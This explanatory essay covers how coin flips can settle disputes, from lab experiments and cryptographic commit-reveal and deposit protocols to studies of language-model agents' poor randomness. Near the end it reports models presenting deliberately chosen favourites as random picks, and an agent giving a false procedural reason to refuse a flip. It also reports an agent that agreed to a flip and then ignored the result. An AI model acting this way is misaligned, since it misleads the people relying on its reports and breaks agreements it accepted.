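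*When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) tested whether people choose the lottery when the result is binding. In the experiment, 180 students played 30 rounds in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, worth $4. In a fight, both players spent money they couldn't get back, and each player's chance of winning was proportional to their spending multiplied by their strength. In half of the sessions, players could first agree to a coin flip. If both agreed, the computer gave the prize to the winner and the round ended. If either refused, they fought.

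If the stronger player has strength a₁, the weaker has strength a₂, and the prize is worth v, each player does best in a fight by spending v·a₁a₂/(a₁ + a₂)². The stronger player then expects v·a₁²/(a₁ + a₂)² from a fight and v/2 from the coin. The coin is better for the stronger player if its chance of winning a fight is below 1/√2, or about 71%, which is the case when it is less than about 2.4 times as strong as the weaker player. The experiment used one strength ratio below this threshold and one above it.

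| | Strengths 1.5 to 1 | Strengths 4 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a fight to the stronger player | 36 | 64 |
| Value of the coin flip | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted share of rounds with a fight | 0% | 100% |
| Actual share | 40% | 63% |
| Prize minus total spending, without the coin | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Prize minus total spending, with the coin | 75.8 | 76.1 |

The coin saved a lot of money in both cases. Unequal strength made fights more common, but by much less than the theory predicts. The weaker players rarely refused the coin, while the stronger ones refused it in 33% of rounds when they were 1.5 times as strong and in 60% when they were four times as strong. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the stronger players may not have thought hard about the choice, since the wrong one had an expected cost of only 14 francs.

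A weighted coin should work better for unequal players, though the experiment didn't test this. At four to one, a fight is worth 64 francs to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker, so both should prefer a coin flip to fighting if it gives the stronger player between a 64% and a 96% chance of winning.

### What losers do when they can refuse

A follow-up experiment let the players choose whether to accept the result of the flip. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, had 198 students play 30 rounds with the same partner for a prize worth $1. The two players were equally strong, and they fought unless both accepted the result. A fight was worth 25 francs to each in theory, and accepting a loss was worth nothing, so the loser should never have accepted.

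In one version every pair saw a flip, in another they could choose whether to see one, and in a third they could choose but each had to pay 5 francs for it. The results for rounds 5 to 29 were as follows:

| | Flip imposed | Flip optional, free | Flip optional, 5 francs each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds in which the pair saw a flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
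| Rounds without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average payoff per player | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

In every version, more than half of the losers accepted the result. The researchers think the fee helped because paying it showed that a player was willing to accept a loss. When the flip was free, looking at it proved little, and one pair looked every time without ever accepting the result. But the fee also discouraged most pairs from flipping, so it led to more fights overall.

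These losers had reasons to comply that the freight agents may lack. They met the same partner in the next round, when they might win, and they gave up only a dollar each time. Two companies in a one-off dispute over $1,000 shouldn't count on a 58% compliance rate.

### Signing a contract before the flip

The agents could sign a contract that obliges the loser to give up the slot, but one of them could cheat while they exchange signatures. If B receives A's signature and withholds its own, the contract binds only A. B can then fight if it loses the flip, while A must give up the slot if it loses. For an even fight, B expects $650 and A $150, as calculated earlier.

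The agents therefore need a fair exchange, which *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) defines as one where each party gets the other's item or neither gets anything, even if one of them cheats. Two parties can't guarantee this by themselves. Even and Yacobi (1980) considered protocols in which a single message completes a signature, and the recipient can't work out any of it beforehand. Whoever receives such a message first can stop and keep the other side's signature without giving its own. Pagnia and Gärtner (1999) gave a broader argument by relating fair exchange to the problem of getting computers to agree when one may crash. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible even when messages arrive on time, unless there is a participant everyone trusts in advance.

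*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) comes close to a fair exchange by releasing the signatures gradually. Each agent creates n pairs of secrets and is bound by the contract once the other agent knows both secrets in any one of those pairs. Each agent first receives one secret from each of the other's pairs by oblivious transfer. They then take turns revealing all their secrets, one bit at a time.

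To keep B from completing a pair, A would have to send false bits for at least one secret in each pair. B notices if it already holds any of those secrets, so A escapes detection with probability at most 2^−n. If B quits early, it is at most one bit ahead, and A needs about twice as much computation as B to find the missing bits. This is nearly fair if A and B have similar computers, but not if B's computers are a thousand times as fast.

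A third party makes the exchange easier. It can collect both items and then pass them on, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner suggest for two anonymous parties who want to reveal their identities simultaneously. In an optimistic protocol, the third party has nothing to do unless there is a dispute:

1. A encrypts its signature with the third party's public key and sends it to B, with a proof that the encryption contains a valid signature.
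2. B checks the proof and sends its own signature to A.
3. A sends B its signature unencrypted.
4. If A doesn't, B takes the encrypted signature to the third party, along with its own. The third party decrypts A's signature for B and forwards B's to A.

If B never replies in step 2, A can ask the third party to cancel the exchange so that B can't complete it later. The judge in *A fair protocol for signing contracts* has a similarly small role. Two honest parties never need the judge, and in a dispute the judge performs a simple computation and keeps no records. The protocol is fair even if the parties' computing power is very unequal.

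Even and colleagues also mention a cancellation centre, where either party can cancel a contract within a fixed period. The freight agents would have to wait until this period ended before flipping the coin, because otherwise the loser could cancel the contract.

### Deposits on a blockchain

A signed contract gives B evidence that A owes it the slot. A deposit is stronger because A loses money if it breaks the agreement. In 2014, two groups of cryptographers showed how parties to a protocol can post deposits on Bitcoin without an escrow company.

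Andrychowicz and colleagues used deposits to run a lottery. Two players each bet one coin, as follows:

1. Each player commits to a secret and locks up a deposit of two coins. The player gets the deposit back by publishing the secret before a deadline, after which the deposit goes to the other player.
2. Both pay their one-coin bets into a joint pot. The two secrets determine who can collect it.
3. Both publish their secrets and recover their deposits.
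4. The winner uses the two secrets to collect the pot.

If A sees that it has lost and doesn't reveal its secret, B can't collect the two-coin pot but gets A's two-coin deposit instead. A therefore loses its deposit by staying silent, and B is no worse off than if it had collected the pot.

Bentov and Kumaresan built their protocols from a simpler transaction called claim-or-refund. One party locks up money that the other can claim by publishing a specified secret before a deadline. If nobody claims it, the money goes back to whoever paid it in. Two parties who have already committed to their secrets can use this for a coin flip:

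1. A locks up a deposit that B can claim by publishing both secrets by 6:10.
2. B locks up an equal deposit that A can claim by publishing A's secret by 6:05.
3. A publishes its secret and collects B's deposit.
4. B, who now knows both secrets, publishes them and collects A's deposit.

If both finish, neither gains or loses money. If B sees in step 4 that it has lost and goes silent, A keeps B's deposit and later gets its own back. If A goes silent in step 3, both get refunds, but A hasn't seen B's secret, so it doesn't know who would have won. A has to pay in first, because otherwise it could publish its secret and take B's deposit before risking any money of its own.

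### How large the deposit must be

In the Bitcoin lottery, the prize is money that the blockchain already holds, so the loser doesn't have to hand anything over. A container slot exists outside the blockchain, so A needs a reason to give it up.

Suppose A holds the slot, which is worth v to it, and has paid a deposit D. If A loses the flip, it can hand over the slot and get D back, or keep the slot and lose D. A therefore hands over the slot if D > v. With a slot worth $1,000 and a deposit of $1,100, keeping the slot leaves A $100 worse off than handing it over.

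This assumes that A always loses its deposit if it keeps the slot. If that happens only with probability π, keeping the slot is worth v + (1 − π)D on average, and A complies only if D > v/π. The required deposit also depends on what A could gain by breaking the agreement:

| Situation after A loses | The deposit must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| A holds the slot and is certain to lose its deposit | $1,000 |
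| A holds the slot and has an 80% chance of losing its deposit | $1,250 |
| A holds the slot and can resell it for $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Neither agent holds the slot, and A can only start an even fight for $200 | $300 |

If neither agent holds the slot, both have to pay a deposit, since either could lose. This costs little for a short dispute. At 10% interest a year, locking up $1,100 for a day costs about 30 cents.

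Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies strong secure equilibria, in which no coalition can harm another player without also harming one of its own members. Brice argues that they are a suitable model for protocols among agents that don't trust each other. A large enough deposit gives the handover this property, because if A harms B by keeping the slot, it also harms itself.

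Establishing whether the handover took place is harder. If B can collect A's deposit just by reporting that A kept the slot, B can take the slot and then lie. If A needs B's signature to get the deposit back, B can refuse to sign until A pays it, say, $500. The agents could avoid both problems by releasing the deposit based on a signed booking record from the carrier, but they would then be relying on the carrier.

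They also rely on the blockchain, which is itself a trusted third party and depends on its own honest majority. On Bitcoin, anyone with more than half of the computing power can keep a transaction out of the record. With such an ally, B could block A's transactions until the deadline and collect A's deposit. Nobody would take over Bitcoin for $1,100, but B might bribe the producers of the next few blocks, so the agents again need a long deadline.

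### Putting the prize in escrow

If someone else holds the slot before the flip, the loser doesn't need to do anything afterwards. Kimbrough and colleagues mention that the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's once played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art. The owner of the art could give the contract to the winner.

The freight agents could similarly sign a joint message instructing the carrier to give the slot to whoever wins. Anyone can check the result from the agents' messages, so if the carrier ignored it, those messages and the signed instruction would prove it. If the carrier tossed the coin itself, it could lie about the result without leaving any evidence. Escrow therefore requires less trust than asking a third party to toss the coin, and neither agent has to lock up any money.

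If the carrier issues slots as digital tokens on a blockchain, a program on that blockchain can hold the token, apply the forfeit rule and send the token to the winner. The carrier must still load the container of whoever presents the token.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

Without escrow or deposits, a loser may still comply because it wants to settle future disputes the same way. Suppose B never agrees to another flip if A breaks the agreement. Each later dispute then costs A $200, the difference between the $500 it expects from a flip and the $300 it expects from an even fight. If another dispute follows each one with probability δ, A can expect δ/(1 − δ) more of them. It complies if

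200·δ/(1 − δ) > its gain from breaking the agreement.

An A that could only start a fight gains $300 by refusing to comply, so it complies if it expects more than 1.5 further disputes, which means δ > 0.6. An A that already holds the slot gains $1,000, so it needs to expect more than five, or δ > 0.83. This incentive disappears if both agents know which dispute will be the last. The loser of the last flip has no reason to comply, so the agents won't flip. That removes the reason to comply in the dispute before it, and so on back to the first. People don't reason this strictly. In the second experiment, most losers complied even though everyone knew it would end after 30 rounds.

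A longer future can also make fighting more attractive. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) found this in theory and in a laboratory experiment, for disputes where a fight changes the two sides' later positions. For instance, suppose the loser of a fight leaves the route for good, and until then each company spends $20 per dispute on staying ready to fight. An even fight for $200 is then worthwhile once a company expects more than ten disputes, including the present one.

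A shift in strength can have the same effect. Powell shows that a patient side will fight now if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is again the fraction of the prize that a fight destroys. If d is 10%, an expected fall of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. A company that would lose ground to its rival by giving up tonight's slot may therefore break the agreement even if the two will meet every week.

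Reputation allows other companies to join in the punishment. If A regularly has disputes with ten companies and all of them would stop flipping with it, A would lose ten times as much in later disputes by breaking the agreement. The signed messages prove to the other companies who won the flip, but those companies need separate evidence of who used the slot. They also need to know who owns the agent, because an owner whose agent has a bad record can replace it with a new one under another name.

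### Suing the owner

A court can order the company that owns A to pay damages, even if the two companies never deal with each other again. The court can rarely act before the ship sails, so B usually gets money instead of the slot. If B has a 0.7 probability of winning its case, and A's owner would then pay $1,000 in damages and $500 in legal costs, breaking the agreement costs that owner $1,050 on average, barely more than the $1,000 it gains by keeping the slot.

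The threat of a lawsuit also has to be credible. If each side pays its own lawyers and suing costs B's owner $2,000, a suit over a $1,000 slot would lose money even if B's owner won, and A's owner knows this. Courts are therefore more useful for larger prizes, or for companies that can combine many small claims into one case.

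## 2024 to 2026: coin flips between AI agents

Software agents can check compliance in a way that companies and states can't. If A can read B's program, it can see before the flip whether B would give up the slot after losing. This helps only if B's owner runs that program and can't overrule it, which a secure processor or a blockchain could ensure. But readable code makes the random bit harder to produce, because an agent that reads another's program may be able to predict everything it does.

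### Random bits from readable code

Suppose A and B are deterministic programs that can read each other's code, and neither has access to anything the other can't predict. Blum's coin flip doesn't work because neither agent can pick a secret bit.

They could try to use digits that neither has computed yet. Each agent picks a number, such as √7, and a position far along its binary expansion. Both agents then compute the two digits, and the XOR decides who gets the slot. Each reads the other's code to check that the other agent chose its digit without knowing the value. In a simpler version, the agents hash their two programs together, and the last bit of the output decides.

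Both methods fail if B's designer sees A's program first. With the hash, the designer can test a draft of B against A's program and, if A would win, change a comment in the draft and try again. Each variant gives B the slot with probability 1/2, so the designer needs two variants on average, and ten are enough 99.9% of the time (1 − 2^−10). The search takes a fraction of a second, and A can't detect it by reading B, because the finished program contains no trace of the discarded drafts. With the digits, the designer can choose B's digit for its value, even though B's code may contain no information about that digit.

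The agents could also promise not to look at some part of each other's code until they have agreed to use it for the flip. That doesn't help either, because B's designer can look at that part of A before B exists.

The companies can remove this advantage of moving second with commitments. Each publishes a commitment to its program, and they reveal the programs only after both commitments are public. B's designer can still try a million drafts but can't tell which would win.

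Commitments solve this problem only if A's program contains something that B's designer can't guess, such as a long random string. If A is a standard program that anyone can download, the designer can search as before. But a company needs a private source of randomness to produce such a string, and the original problem ruled that out.

The repaired version is Blum's coin flip with programs instead of bits, so it also needs a rule that a company forfeits if it refuses to reveal its program.

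### Programs with a shared random sequence

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. The players submit their programs simultaneously, so nobody can tailor a program to an opponent's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two versions. In a correlated program game, all programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each also gets a private sequence. In an uncorrelated program game, they get only private sequences.

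The freight dispute shows what the shared sequence is worth. Suppose each program either claims the slot or yields, a fight costs each side $200 as before, and nobody gets the slot if both yield. The payoffs to A and B are then:

| | B claims | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A claims | $300, $300 | $1,000, $0 |
| A yields | $0, $1,000 | $0, $0 |

With a shared sequence, the programs can use one of its numbers as a coin flip to decide which claims and which yields, so each gets $500 on average. With only private sequences, they have to randomise independently. If each claims with probability p, each gets 1,000p − 700p² dollars on average, which peaks at about $357 when p = 5/7. They then fight 51% of the time, and both yield 8% of the time, leaving the slot unused. No other pair of independent probabilities gives both programs more than $357.

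A program also needs a reason to yield when it loses. Tennenholtz, who defined the equilibrium of such games in 2004, used programs that compare texts, for example by cooperating only with an exact copy of themselves. Such programs are fragile, because two companies that write the same rule in slightly different code will end up fighting. Cooper and colleagues instead use programs that run their opponents and respond to what they do. With a shared sequence, such a program works as follows:

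1. It counts how many numbers in the sequence come before the first one below a small threshold ε. Call this count T.
2. If T = 0, it acts as it would in the first round of a repeated game.
3. Otherwise, it simulates T earlier rounds. For each one, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the shared sequence with some of the first numbers removed.
4. It treats the simulated actions as the history of the game and chooses its own action accordingly.

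Every simulated program gets a shorter stretch of the sequence before the first number below ε, so the simulations eventually stop. The simulated programs also can't detect that they are being simulated.

Suppose A's program follows the coin until it sees B claim out of turn, and claims every time after that. If B always claimed, it would win outright only if it got through the simulated history undetected. With ε = 0.01, always claiming would earn B about $307 on average, compared with $500 for following the coin. A's program can also punish an opponent for replacing the shared coin with a private one, because the simulation returns a special symbol whenever a program reads its private sequence.

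Cooper and colleagues prove that with a shared sequence, these programs can reach any payoffs feasible for the group, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force it down to. In the freight dispute that minimum is $300, so the even split at $500 each qualifies.

Without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Cooper and colleagues get a general positive result only for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The freight dispute isn't such a game, because claiming is worth $1,000 if the other agent yields and only $300 if it doesn't. It isn't known exactly which payoffs simulation can reach in other games.

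The shared sequence is an assumption of the model, and the freight agents don't have one. They could read one from a public beacon after submitting their programs. Each owner could also write a random bit into their program, and the two programs could then read both bits and take the XOR. This works only because the owners submit at the same time.

### Asking a language model for a random bit

Many software agents now run on language models. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in a program game could be prompts that a model interprets. If such a program calls for a coin toss, the simplest way to implement it is to have the model pick heads or tails, but models are bad at choosing randomly.

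In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to flip a coin in 200 separate conversations. It answered heads 85% of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of cases. When they forbade 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven newer models toss a coin 50 times each without writing out any reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose tails every time in English but heads 90% of the time in French. GPT-5.1 chose heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese.

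In the most recent measurements, Foster (2026, *Do Language Models Mix?*) told models to pick a particular letter with probability 1/2 and another letter otherwise. The three commercial models that Foster tested could reason before answering, unlike the models in Zheng and colleagues' test.

| Model | Most frequent answer | Distance from one half | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Heads, 85% | 0.35 | Jang and colleagues |
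| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tails, 100% | 0.50 | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | Heads, 84% | 0.34 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Grok 4 Fast | Tails, 66% | 0.16 | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Luna | Named letter, 84% | 0.34 | Foster |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Named letter, 63% | 0.13 | Foster |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Named letter, 51% | 0.01 | Foster |

The results from Zheng and colleagues are for English prompts. Fifty tosses of a fair coin usually produce between 18 and 32 heads, so Grok's result is only just outside the range of chance. Gemini's 51% is an average of two biased results. Gemini picked the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first, and 67% when it came second. An opponent who knew the order could exploit this.

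The models do worse with weighted coins. When Foster asked for unequal odds, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely option, and GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. If one of these models tossed a nine-to-one coin for the slot, the agent with the weaker claim would almost never win, so it would lose nearly all of the $100 it should expect on average.

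When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities of a described distribution instead of drawing from it, its answers were almost exactly right. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the sampling failure to generating the random number rather than choosing the distribution. It also found that models can run a pseudorandom number generator in their written reasoning if given the code and a seed, though this can fail as the calculation gets more complicated. For the freight agents, the seed would also have to be secret, because otherwise B could run the same generator.

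Part of the cause seems to be instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Jang and colleagues compared models before and after it. On a fair coin, Llama 3.1 8B's distance from one half rose from 0.05 to 0.41, and Mistral 7B's rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same side. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studied random whole numbers, also found that the tuned model's numbers were less uniform in all 15 usable pairs of models.

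Better prompts bring a model's flips somewhat closer to the requested probability. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models for a 0 or a 1 at 101 different probabilities. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the frequencies from Llama 3.1 70B were off by 25 percentage points on average. With the best wording, which gave both probabilities, the error fell to 12 points. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference across models.

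Xiao and colleagues got a larger improvement by adapting rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. An ordinary program supplies a random bit, and the model only decides whether to accept or reject it. This reduced Llama's average error across four wordings from 20 points to 6. For a fair coin, however, the correct rule is to accept every bit from a fair source, so the agents could use the source directly, without the model.

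### What a predictable bit does to a flip

One random bit is enough to make Blum's flip fair, so A only has to make sure its own bit is random. Suppose A lets a model choose the bit it commits to, and the model picks heads 84% of the time. The commitment still hides the bit, but B can assume it is heads and reply accordingly. B then wins 84% of the time without breaking the cryptography or the rules. On a $1,000 slot, A's owner loses $340 on average compared with a fair flip.

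Two honest agents can also produce an unfair result. If both use a model that picks heads 84% of the time, their bits match with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. The agent that wins on a match therefore has a large advantage that neither intended.

A could ask the model for several bits and XOR them. If the answers were independent, ten of them would bring the result within about one percentage point of one half. But if the model always says heads, the result is equally predictable however many answers A combines. Answers in the same conversation also aren't independent. When Foster showed models their earlier choices, five of the six picked the named letter close to half the time, but only because they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. That would seriously weaken the majority protocol, which needs a new bit in every round, because B sees each of A's bits before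 replying to the next and could guess most of them.

The random string in a hash commitment is vulnerable in the same way. Rotem calculated the tiny chances of cheating by assuming that nobody can guess this string. When Zheng and colleagues asked for random four-digit PINs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept producing the same one. If A's model makes up the string, B can run the same model thousands of times, hash the strings it produces most often with a 0 and a 1, and check whether any hash matches A's commitment.

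Models can also favor the results they prefer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to choose at random between pairs of leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker, and asked the same models in a separate conversation which activities they preferred. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models picked their preferred activities more often. A tool that gave the exact time didn't remove the bias, although the models could have used it to make a random choice. The models mostly presented their picks as random, sometimes even when summaries of their reasoning showed that they had chosen their favorite on purpose.

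Using a clock reading doesn't stop A's model from choosing the winner, because it can assign a meaning to odd and even seconds after reading the time. B should be wary of any flip in which A's model reads a random source and reports the winner, even if the source is good.

A simple practical fix is to give the models a tool that returns a random number. In Foster's experiment, this reduced the average error of all six models from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 points or less, which is about what random draws would produce in a sample of that size. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the models used the tool in nearly every case.

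They were less reliable when they had to decide for themselves whether to randomise. Foster had them play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the tool for every decision when the prizes were symmetric, but for only 38% when one prize was four times as large. For Gemma 4 31B, the rate fell from 98% to 7% once that prize was at least twice as large. An opponent who had learned the habits of four of the six models could have earned about 4% to 14% more against them than in equilibrium, even though the tool was available.

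Companies that want their agents to flip coins should therefore have ordinary code draw the bits, compute the hashes and check the opening. The model would then decide whether to propose a flip, and would carry out the result.

### A coin flip in a staffing dispute

In *TRILEMMA* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), language-model agents proposed coin flips to each other during an experiment on how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In a simulated company, five employees each have an agent that reads their private messages and posts in their name. The agents have half an hour to staff two projects. Each project needs one of two data scientists, and one project also requires working with a particular engineer. Both data scientists have privately refused to work with him again because he has harassed them. Their agents therefore compete for the place on the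 other project, while the product manager's agent chairs the discussion and presses them for reasons.

In one version, the agents had strong instructions to keep private information private. Taraz and colleagues ran it 80 times with eight models, using the same model for all five agents in each run. In 11 runs, an agent mentioned flipping a coin or drawing lots, usually because the chair's agent proposed it. The agents carried out a flip in only two of those runs.

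In one of the two runs, the chair's agent announced that it had flipped heads and named the winner. The losing agent left its employee's claim to the contested place unchanged, and the other project remained unstaffed. In the other run, the loser's agent had promised in writing to accept the result, and it did. Taraz and colleagues don't say who made that flip. Two flips are far too few to estimate how often such agents comply, but the difference between the runs suggests asking for a promise beforehand may be worthwhile.

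The other agents couldn't verify the announced flip. The tools Taraz and colleagues list let agents send messages, edit the staffing board, manage calendars, notify their employees and read the clock, but none produces random numbers or computes a hash. The chair's model therefore probably just generated the word "heads", with the biases described above. The chair had instructions to be neutral, so it acted as a trusted third party, but nothing prevented it from picking the winner.

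Most agents that refused a flip gave procedural reasons. One said, "A coin flip now would be a do-over of a closed call," but its private reasoning showed that it really objected to the 50% chance that its employee would have to work with the engineer. Another wrote that a public draw "decides nothing". In a run with a different model, the agents argued about the rule for the draw. The engineer's agent reinterpreted which message counted as the first after a deadline, and two other agents checked its reading against the timestamps.

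The prospect of a flip also put confidentiality at risk. In a version of the experiment without confidentiality instructions, one agent had decided not to say that a colleague was the obstacle. It changed its mind because it judged that disclosure would do much less harm than a coin flip would.

The refusals made sense for these agents. If both data scientists kept their claims, the project with the engineer stayed empty, and neither had to work with him. The simulation didn't enforce a valid staffing, and under the standard confidentiality instructions only 16 of 70 runs produced one. A standoff got both agents most of what they wanted with little downside, so they had nothing to gain from even a perfectly fair flip. In the freight dispute, by contrast, an agent that refuses to flip risks a fight that costs $200 and that it may lose.

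The stakes also differed. Losing the container slot costs a company money, while these employees had said they would quit rather than work with the engineer again. An agent could reasonably conclude that it had no authority to risk their resignations on a coin flip. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how agents would treat an ordinary commercial flip, although it shows that some will agree to a flip and then ignore the result.

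### Fixed rules and standing deals

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need a coin. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents shared one machine. Each had its own programming tasks and deadlines. They bid for turns on the machine with a limited supply of credits and could message each other privately. In one exchange, an agent proposed breaking ties by ascending task number, arguing that every agent could apply this rule without coordinating. In another, an agent cited the same rule as established practice.

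A fixed rule avoids the technical problems of a coin flip. Everyone gets the same answer, nobody has to trust a source of randomness, and no agent gains anything by aborting. But an agent can see who would win before deciding whether to support the rule, just as it can with yesterday's oil price. The rule is reasonably fair over many disputes if the numbers are unrelated to what the agents want and no agent can choose its own number. In a single dispute over a container slot, the agent that would lose has good reason to object.

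Some of Kumar and colleagues' agents also made standing agreements to alternate, and kept promises even when breaking them would have brought an immediate advantage. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." These arrangements depended on memory. GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of negotiation rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they couldn't. This fits the idea that repeated dealings can make a loser comply, but some agreements broke down into bidding wars late in a run. Such agreements were rare or absent in the smaller and older models.

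Nobody seems to have published a test or described a deployment in which language-model agents flipped a coin using a commitment, a public beacon or escrow. A company could be using such a flip without disclosing it. The nearest experiment on cheating, by Kerenidis and Cherrat, used simulated quantum agents rather than language models.

Developers have already proposed or built some of the parts for other purposes. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a message format for sealed bids over A2A, an open protocol for communication between agents. Bidders commit to their bids with a hash and reveal them later. Two agents could use the same pattern for Blum's flip if they replaced the bids with random bits and agreed on a forfeit rule. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes language models that have their own blockchain wallets and evaluate each other's answers under a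 commit-and-reveal protocol. Agents with such wallets could also post deposits.

A useful test would give two agents a prize that both want, a real penalty for failing to agree, and a flip that both can check. It could separately measure how often they accept the flip, how often the loser goes silent before the result is public, and how often the loser hands over the prize. The staffing experiment partly addressed the first and last of these, but it had no verifiable coin and no penalty that would have made a fair flip attractive.
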